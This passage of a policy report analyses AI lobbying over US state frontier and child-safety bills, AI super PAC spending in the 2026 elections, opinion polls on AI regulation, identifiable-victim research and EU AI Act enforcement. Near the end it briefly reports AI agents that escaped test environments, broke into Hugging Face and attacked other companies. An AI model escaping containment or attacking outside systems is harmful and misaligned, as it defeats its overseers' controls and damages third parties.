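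Even SB 1047 had some industry support. Anthropic tentatively backed the amended bill in a letter to Governor Newsom, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

Companies have also split over child safety, sometimes according to who would have to do the work. One federal bill would have app stores verify the ages of young smartphone users. Areas Munhoz and Brody (2025) reported in *The tech battles won't slow down in 2026* that parent groups came up with the idea and Meta, a social media company, promoted it, while Apple, which runs an app store, sent its chief executive to Congress to argue against it. Opponents then used Meta's support as an argument against the bill, so a company's endorsement can also hurt a bill's chances.

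### What companies spent on lobbying

The best-documented lobbying campaign opposed New York's RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in the state in 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organising online petitions. From June the network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Google showed the network's advertisements about RAISE more than 6 million times, for almost $60,000.

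The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies and universities, spent much less. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that its advertisements against RAISE cost between $17,000 and $25,000 but may have reached more than two million people.

Large companies also lobbied on RAISE. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) noted that Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, the month after the legislature passed the bill.

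In California, Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, which it eventually endorsed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two PACs mostly supported pro-technology candidates in the state. The two figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's lobbying concerned a single bill, while Meta was trying to influence who would write many future ones.

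Comparing what companies spent on child-safety and frontier bills is even harder. A federal lobbying report gives one total per client for each quarter and lists the bills, without dividing the money among them. Andrew Gounardes, the New York senator who co-sponsored RAISE, can at least compare how intense the lobbying was, because he also wrote a law to protect children on social media. He told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies tried and failed to stop that law two years earlier. Sponsors have a reason to make their opponents sound formidable, but his comparison suggests that a child-safety bill can provoke as much resistance as a frontier bill when it costs companies money.

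### How the audit requirement left the RAISE Act

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says RAISE lost its audit requirement because of months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. To support that claim, the records would have to show that industry groups wanted the audits removed and applied pressure before the requirement was dropped.

Sources disagree about the timing. The NYU center and eWeek believe the requirement was still in the bill that passed in June 2025, while CSIS places it only in the initial version. Dougherty says instead that New York requires a single audit, when a company becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

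CSIS is probably right. Transformer's October 2025 article describes the main duties in the bill that had passed, and audits are not among them. Dayen in *The American Prospect*, City & State (2025) and the San Francisco Public Press all describe what Governor Hochul's negotiations removed, and none of them mentions audits. The Public Press's omission is the strongest evidence of the three, because its reporter was looking for signs of industry influence and noticed that California had removed audits from SB 53.

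If the audit requirement was dropped before June, the advertising campaign and Hochul's rewriting of the bill came too late to be the cause, but earlier lobbying could have been. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied legislators before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, also sent AI companies two drafts before introducing it, and some responded in detail. Legislators may instead have doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. The dated versions of the bill can show when the requirement was dropped, but not why.

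The case for industry influence is stronger for the changes Hochul proposed in December 2025, which copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A representative of Tech:NYC, a local industry association, had told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the bill to be more like California's. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, Dayen reported.

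The switch from a training-cost threshold to a revenue threshold especially helped investors, because it exempts heavily funded startups with little revenue so far from the main duties. Transformer cites Safe Superintelligence, the company led by AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as an example.

Another change weakened incident reporting. Gounardes's original bill would have required companies to report the theft of a model's weights immediately. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. The Public Press concludes that the law now documents disasters rather than warning of them. This is slightly overstated, because the California definitions that New York copied also cover some deceptive behaviour by models before anyone is hurt.

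None of this proves that donations changed Hochul's mind. The bill's supporters had given her money too, and a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted in October raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Of 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 were in favour. According to people who spoke to Transformer for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Hochul's proposal also went further than Tech:NYC had asked. It replaced some wording that the association preferred to California's. The industry also did not get the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents that it had demanded, as the New York Law Journal (2025) pointed out. A governor who disliked having two different state laws, or who feared losing AI companies, might have made the same changes without any donations.

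Better evidence may exist but remain private. New York doesn't publish the negotiations between a governor and legislators over amendments. California's legislature refused to release documents about its contacts with the industry over SB 53, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic may have made SB 315 possible, or the companies may have supported it because it required little of them. Both could be true. If frontier bills need company support to pass, developers in effect have a veto.

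The audit requirements are the best evidence for the first reading. In California in 2025, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and the legislature removed the bill's audit requirement. In Illinois, both companies supported the bill, and the audit requirement stayed in. Trade groups opposed both bills. A sponsor can more easily answer a trade group's warning that a bill will drive developers away when two of the largest developers support it.

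Legislatures passed SB 1047 despite OpenAI's opposition and RAISE despite opposition from trade groups, which left the governors as the obstacle. In Illinois, Governor Pritzker seems to have needed little persuading. When he signed SB 315, he said many people in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profited from the lack of regulation, though Anthropic's representatives were in the room.

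The second reading explains the companies' motives better. Apart from the audit, the Illinois law added little to what California already required of them. OpenAI had spoken in favour of matching state laws, which spare a company the expense of complying with a stricter or very different one. The companies did accept a new duty in the audit, but it was inexpensive.

It is not known whether Illinois would have passed the law without developers' support. A more informative case would be a bill that developers supported even though it required them to change how they build or release models.

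### The campaign groups and what they want

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. By April 2026 it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. Brockman was paying for campaigns against state regulation in the same year that OpenAI endorsed a state frontier-AI law.

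The network wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It is modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that spent heavily on the 2024 elections on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, is also Fairshake's spokesman.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour regulating AI and restricting exports of AI chips to China. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated non-profit on condition that the group didn't spend it on elections. The gift could still help the network's political work, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other donations on politics. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief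 executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network.

The frontier bill's supporters are now organised, unlike the public in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. According to Gage's figures, super PACs that favoured AI safeguards had spent $44.4 million by early November 2026, compared with $27.9 million by those that favoured lighter regulation. However, much of the safety side's funding depends on one developer, so the contest is partly between companies.

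The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The sponsor of a chatbot bill therefore has less to fear from either network than the sponsor of a state frontier bill, which is the kind of law Leading the Future wants Congress to override.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

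Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target. In December, the week Hochul proposed rewriting RAISE, the network released its first advertisement attacking him for the bill. Gounardes said the campaign was "focused solely and wholly" on that subject.

The Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 became the most expensive AI contest of the year. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and safety-minded groups spent about $19 million for him. Around $15 million of that came from Public First, and the rest came from allies such as Dream NYC, which drew on staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Together the two sides spent at least 20 times as much as the American Innovators Network's documented spending on lobbying and advertising in New York.

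Most of the money arrived late. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had recorded only $9.67 million. It also listed donations to Bores from AI company employees, including $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the attacks on Bores.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result was hardly a defeat for it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that he also supported a halt to building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

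The spending's effect on the result is unclear. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047 and now works for the advocacy group Encode, said Bores was polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. If so, the attacks helped him, but the safety groups outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so his rise could equally have come from their advertising. Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. The rival networks also disagreed about whether their early advertisements were working. *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that each network gave Transformer a poll that supported its own side.

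Winning the seat may not have been the main purpose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future was warning them not to regulate AI without involving the industry, and Public First was promising to defend those who did. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), adding that one junior member would have little influence over AI law.

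At least one Republican, Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. His frontier bill had failed in Utah after White House pressure, but he criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day that Bores lost.

### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered in the general election. Gage counts three such races, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only the Senate race in South Carolina. Two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million there supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

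According to Stan, AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, about a third of it on the Bores primary. They became cautious afterward. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

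Backing candidates in safe seats makes a group's record look better than it is. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The overall win rate of about 92% that Fairshake reported is therefore weak evidence that its money elected anyone.

The safety groups did better, but mostly where they had backed Democrats. Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, while most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry, and Gage credits them with 11 defeats out of 11. But that total counts one Ohio senator twice, and nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House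 seats. The candidates' party predicts these results at least as well as their position on AI does.

The advertisements are also a poor guide to what voters thought about AI regulation, because some didn't mention it. Before the Texas primary in March, a Leading the Future group spent about $372,000 promoting Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement's closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

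Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after these defeats, which could help frontier bills in 2027. Legislators who quietly decide not to introduce a bill leave no record, so it is hard to establish how much that fear held such bills back before. But fear of the super PACs can't explain why frontier bills were so rare in the first place. Only six or seven were before state legislatures in 2025, and most of those legislatures had finished their sessions when Leading the Future launched that August.

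## Opinion polls and experiments on identifiable victims

In 2026, about as many American voters supported safety standards for the most powerful AI models as supported standards for children's chatbots, but fewer felt strongly about the standards for powerful models. This gives some support to the explanation that deepfake and child-safety laws passed because public demand for them was more intense. The explanation that identifiable victims helped those laws pass is based mainly on experiments on charitable giving, and the largest recent attempts to reproduce those experiments have failed.

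### Strong support in the Third Way poll

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in July 2026 with the polling firm GBAO. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) gives the results for three proposals that roughly correspond to deepfake laws, chatbot laws and frontier bills.

| Proposal | Total support | Strong support | Strong supporters as a share of all supporters |
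|---|---|---|---|
| Protect victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI content | 89% | 74% | 83% |
| Safety standards for chatbots used by children | 83% | 70% | 84% |
| Safety standards for the most powerful AI models | 84% | 58% | 69% |

Total support was one point higher for frontier standards than for chatbot standards, which is within the margin of error of about three points for a sample of 1,000. But strong support was 12 points lower for frontier standards, a gap too large for chance to explain. Another 26% of people supported frontier standards only mildly, compared with 13% for chatbot standards.

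The difference in intensity gives legislators a reason to put the chatbot bill first. But 58% is still a majority, so public opposition does not explain why frontier bills stalled.

Wording may explain part of the gap. In Whittaker's description, the first proposal mentions victims and the second mentions children, but the third mentions neither a victim nor a danger. Voters might have backed frontier standards more strongly if the pollsters had mentioned biological attacks. The first proposal also covers scams, so it is a poor measure of support for deepfake laws alone.

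Whittaker concludes that voters worry more about immediate, practical harms than about abstract threats. Their top concern was online predators who target children and teenagers, ahead of the cost of living, while the pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half. Whittaker also concludes that voters want a "middle path" on AI, which suits Third Way, a group that promotes moderate policies. The ranking is weak evidence of how voters view catastrophic risk, because someone can be relaxed about the pace of AI development and still fear an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.

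Voters who wanted children protected disagreed about who should do it. In the same poll, 52% said parents should be mainly responsible for keeping children safe online, and 37% wanted the government to set basic standards. Fathers clearly preferred parental responsibility, while mothers leaned slightly towards government. Congress is similarly split, which may be one reason this popular cause produced so many rival bills.

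### How few voters rank AI as a top issue

Many people who say AI could be disastrous give other issues priority. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters did the first and not the second, which leaves very few who did both:

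- Expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two: 27% − 25% = 2%
- Ranked AI in their top two without expecting extinction: 6% − 2% = 4%

The groups are small and the figures are rounded, but most of the voters who cared most about AI apparently had something other than extinction in mind, plausibly jobs or data centres.

The title of Jain's article exaggerates, since a person can care about AI and still put the economy and health care above it. The 27% may be exaggerated too. Telling a pollster that extinction is likely has no consequences for the respondent, and some people who say it may not believe it firmly enough to change their vote.

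Other rankings also put AI low. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters in the November midterms called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten or so chose other issues. Gizmodo reported a survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue.

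Low interest in AI can't by itself explain why frontier bills did worse than chatbot bills, since both are about AI. But a chatbot bill is also a child-safety bill, so its sponsor can appeal to parents who already worry about what their children do online, even if they have never thought about AI policy. The sponsor of a frontier bill has to rely much more on concern about AI itself, and few voters rank AI as their most important issue.

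### How much the wording matters

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results:

- Mandatory safeguards 78%, no regulation 8%
- Mandatory safeguards 66%, a ban on more powerful systems 21%
- A ban on more powerful systems 63%, no regulation 17%

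Support for a ban on stronger AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was safeguards instead of no regulation. Evidently, many people who chose the ban just wanted some kind of rule. A headline saying that 63% of voters want the ban would therefore be badly misleading about public opinion, even though it accurately reports the answers to one question.

The AI Policy Institute calls its research independent, but the title it gave the research suggests which result it wants people to notice. It also claims that its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that this isn't true of the three choices above. The safeguards option mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control but no cost, delay or loss of competitiveness. Two other questions did include critics' arguments, such as slower innovation and too much government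 control. Support on those was lower but still clear, at 59% for national-security testing and 65% for a formal safety review.

The highest figures came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. For example, 84% agreed with a single statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Anyone who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no good way to answer. And 86%, including 83% of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. SB 1047 would have required something similar. Its author left the requirement out of the bill that became law, which shows that broad agreement doesn't protect an idea once legislators have to weigh its cost to companies.

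Child-safety campaigners ask leading questions too. Tech Oversight's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), a poll for a group that campaigns against large technology companies, told voters about trial evidence that Meta and Google had buried research on damage from their products. It then asked whether "Big Tech" should be held accountable, which few people would be likely to oppose.

Polls whose sponsors have less stake in the outcome show similar results. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, is more reliable than the AI Policy Institute's survey because it used a panel based on random sampling, while the institute relied on people who had signed up to take surveys. Of 1,320 adults questioned in June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. A Fox News poll also found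 that voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

Before asking for their opinion, a University of Maryland survey gave people arguments for and against requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI systems that make decisions. A majority found it convincing that this would be government overreach and would violate companies' privacy, but 74% still favored the requirement.

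Wording also affects how divided the parties seem. The AI Policy Institute describes partisan differences as negligible, and 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in its poll preferred safeguards to no regulation. But Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise a Republican administration. A Republican legislator could reasonably conclude from these polls that supporters would tolerate a frontier bill but were not demanding one. That may help explain why only Democratic states have passed frontier laws so far.

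On preemption, only 16% of the institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Half chose a compromise in which states could act until Congress did. Third Way's poll, which offered no such compromise, found 37% support for eliminating state laws that slow AI down. (Whittaker's article also gives 15%, which may refer to strong support.) Preemption was unpopular in both polls, so its supporters in Congress had good reason to attach it to something voters liked, such as child safety.

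### A choice experiment in seven countries

Ordinary polls ask about whole proposals, so it can be hard to tell which part people like. In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary policies whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer. From thousands of these choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each policy aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. Each participant made nine choices, with three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

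Americans chose policies aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. Americans preferred government rules to company rules but had no clear preference between national and international regulation.

Before asking respondents to choose, the researchers described the benefits and risks of AI at similar length, so loaded wording is a less likely explanation for the result. But they didn't ask about deepfakes, chatbots or catastrophic risk, and respondents could take "safety" to mean protection from whatever harm they had in mind. The study therefore can't show whether people would prefer a chatbot law to a frontier-risk law. Respondents' preference for safety was nearly the same for work, policing and war, though, so there is no sign that people want protection from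 only one kind of AI harm.

People with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than others. Most legislators and governors come from this group. If they share its views, some of the gap between polls and laws may reflect politicians' own opinions rather than industry pressure, though Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey politicians separately. The group also favoured government authority over AI more than others did, so its members were not simply against regulation.

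### Small and Loewenstein's donation experiments

In 1987 a toddler named Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, and people sent her family more than $700,000. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) points out that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. Cases like this inspired research on the identifiable victim effect, but they are poor evidence for it. Donors also learned Jessica's age and followed her rescue in the news, and they may have responded to those details rather than to the mere fact that she was a specific person.

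Small and Loewenstein therefore tested identification without any details. They gave university students $10 each, then had them draw cards to decide which half would lose the money. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it. In one version, students drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give. In the other, they decided first and drew afterwards. Nobody learned who their partner was. Students who had already drawn their partner's number gave $3.42 on average, 61% more than the $2.12 given by those who had not.

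The second experiment took place in airports, shopping centres and other public places around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to build a house for a needy family. The letter described four families. In one version, the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and in the other it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average if the choice had been made and $2.33 if it had not.

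This is the closest laboratory equivalent of the difference between a chatbot's known victims and the unknown victims of a future catastrophe, but it is not very close. Some family was certain to get the house, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen, and many people doubt that it will. Someone who is reluctant to pay for protection against an uncertain danger is not necessarily indifferent to unidentified victims.

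The evidence was also weaker than the large differences suggest. The laboratory study assigned its 76 students to conditions in groups of about ten, but its statistical test treated every student as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it was. The result in Pittsburgh only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### The failed replications

Most later studies tested a stronger form of identification, in which donors see a name, an age or a photograph. A 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 such comparisons and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. For two groups of equal size, that amounts to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. The difference in Small and Loewenstein's laboratory study was about six times as large:

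- Meta-analysis: 2 × .05 = .10 standard deviations
- Laboratory study: ($3.42 − $2.12) ÷ $2.18 = .60 standard deviations

Identifying a single victim raised giving slightly, with a correlation of .10, while identifying a group seemed, if anything, to reduce it. The effect was most reliable for a single photographed child who was poor and not to blame. Parents who show legislators a picture of one dead teenager come close to these conditions, but even then the effect in the studies was small.

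New experiments with larger samples then found no bias towards identifiable victims. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), one of the best-known studies in the field, reported that teaching people about this bias made them give less to identifiable victims without giving more to statistical ones. Maier and colleagues repeated the study and found no sign of the bias itself. They estimated the effect at zero, and it could have explained at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*.

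Another team repeated a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Kogut and Ritov, who had found that identification increased giving only when there was a single victim. In the new version, 1,835 Americans read about one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs. They then said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give towards a life-saving drug. Neither identification nor the number of children made a detectable difference.

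*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with real donations to children in need. The 3,671 participants chose between a payment that was better for themselves and one that was better for a child. The first experiment used Small and Loewenstein's method, in which the researchers had either already chosen the child or would do so later. In the second, some participants saw the child's name, age, gender, nationality and photograph. In both experiments, identified children received no more than the others when participants knew how their choice would affect the child.

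A choice between two fixed payments could miss an effect on how much people give, the effect seen in the 2003 laboratory study. But in Pittsburgh, identifying the victim also increased the share of people who gave anything, from 57% to 70%. Vu and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the 2016 meta-analysis to allow for the possibility that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. They estimated an average correlation of .002, practically zero. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the statistical method can pull real effects towards zero, so an estimate near zero doesn't prove there is no effect. This is a fair objection to the reanalysis, but it doesn't apply to the new experiments, which used newly collected data. The effect of identification on donations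 is probably tiny, if it exists at all.

### What victims do in politics

These results make it harder to argue that chatbot laws passed because people naturally care more about individuals than about statistics. But they don't show that victims are unimportant in politics. The experiments test whether a stranger will give a few more dollars when a victim is identified and everything else stays the same, whereas in a legislature most other things change too.

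Victims' families can testify, sue and lobby, as the parents behind the chatbot laws did. They can influence even legislators who feel no more sympathy for a named child than for an unnamed one.

Identifiable victims also provide evidence of harm. A teenager's conversations with a chatbot, for example, can show what the product did and which safeguard was missing. Experimenters try to remove such information to isolate the effect of identification, but a legislator should want it. Legislators who respond to these conversations may be reacting to proof of harm rather than to an identifiable victim. That would fit the explanation based on sincere doubts about frontier risk at least as well as the one based on identifiable victims. The two explanations are hard to separate because cases with known victims usually also have the best evidence.

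Vu and colleagues found that when the child was unidentified, people behaved more selfishly if they could avoid learning how their choice would affect the child. This might matter in politics, because a legislator who sits through a parent's testimony can't easily avoid learning about the harm. Legislators may hear no such testimony about the people a frontier bill might save, so they can more easily put off thinking about them. The comparison is speculative, since deciding on a bill is very different from splitting a few dollars.

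Small and Loewenstein describe earlier research by Jenni and Loewenstein on four possible causes of the identifiable victim effect: victims may be more vivid, their suffering more certain, blame easier to assign after the event, or the victims a larger share of the group at risk. Only the last had strong support. People find it worse when a disease kills all 100 members of a group than when it kills 100 people scattered across a country. By that reasoning, and contrary to the usual account, a catastrophe that threatened everyone should arouse exceptional concern. If frontier bills lack support for a psychological reason, uncertainty about whether the danger is real seems a more likely cause than the number of victims.

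### Named laws, disasters and prevention

Sponsors sometimes name a bill after a victim, as SB 1119's supporters did with Adam's Law. A name makes a bill easier to remember and more awkward to oppose, but it is hard to tell how much this helps. Bills named after victims tend to have sympathetic families behind them and address a harm that few people dispute, so many would do well under any title. People also remember the named bills that passed and forget the ones that failed. A fair test would compare named and unnamed bills with similar provisions in the same legislature. Frontier bills have no victim to be named after, so they would gain little even if naming clearly helped.

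Examples of disasters that led to laws have the same weakness, because disasters that led to nothing are easy to overlook. Still, opinion can shift quickly when a danger becomes real. Lundgren and Tallberg note that views on nuclear regulation have been very sensitive to major events. Jain compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain also thinks it is too early to know how AI will affect elections.

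Anthropic restricted Mythos between the spring and summer waves of Annenberg's surveys, so comparing the two waves gives a rough test of whether the model had such an effect on the public.

| Opinion | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

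The small rise in demand for regulation could easily be chance. Opposition to data centres grew much more in the same few months, so people could change their minds about AI, but apparently not because of a model most of them could not use. A question about regulation in general might miss growing concern about frontier models. Even so, Mythos appears from these figures to have alarmed officials much more than voters.

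A politician who prevents a disaster may also get little credit for it. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters reward spending on disaster relief more than spending on prevention. Small and Loewenstein similarly observe that donors are more interested in rescuing victims than in stopping people from becoming victims. If voters treat AI the same way, a governor who signs a frontier bill risks a fight with industry now to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody will ever know it was prevented.

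This applies only partly to AI. Unlike regulation, relief gives voters money. Voters also know that floods and hurricanes will return, but they disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will ever happen. More importantly, chatbot laws are preventive too, since they can't help the teenagers whose deaths inspired them, only children who might otherwise be harmed later. If voters just undervalued prevention, these laws should have struggled as well. A law passed soon after a death may get the credit that voters give to relief because it looks like a response to that death.

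## The same two kinds of law in other countries

Like the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea have acted faster against intimate deepfakes than on frontier models. But the EU and South Korea have also enacted duties for frontier developers, which Congress has not done. The UK had no such duties in law when its latest deepfake offence took effect in February 2026, although its government faced the fewest obstacles to passing them.

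### How frontier duties entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the models behind them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The European Parliament then pushed for duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The member states' governments, which must also approve EU laws, were reluctant from the start, according to CSIS. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should only have to follow codes of conduct. France and Germany were home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two of the few European companies building large models.

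Under the compromise, the Act sets out short, general duties and a code of practice supplies the details. The Act became law in June 2024. Developers of any general-purpose model must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", such as a threat to public safety across the EU, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

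The systemic-risk duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about 18 models above the European threshold in May 2026 and three above the American one. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so both counts are probably too low. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. That power partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models might be just as dangerous.

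### The code of practice and the Commission's powers

The code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must have outside experts evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. The industry complained that this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group drafting the measures on risk, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The outside evaluators test the model itself, whereas the auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has followed its own plan.

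The code's signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A single death is enough to require a report, so the code covers incidents far smaller than the catastrophes American frontier laws are meant to prevent. It also covers risks those laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation of the public.

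*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission could not penalise anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission), a power no American state has over frontier models.

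So far the Commission has been cautious. It says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with companies. In July, the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and another 38 on AI safety. The Commission also has to consider how Washington will react. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

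In July, days before the new powers began, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. By October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December the Commission was still assessing their replies and might open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

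Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents had escaped from test environments. If the exemption applies, California's SB 53 at least partly covers what the EU law leaves out, because it requires companies to explain how they manage the risks of models they use internally.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and what it banned

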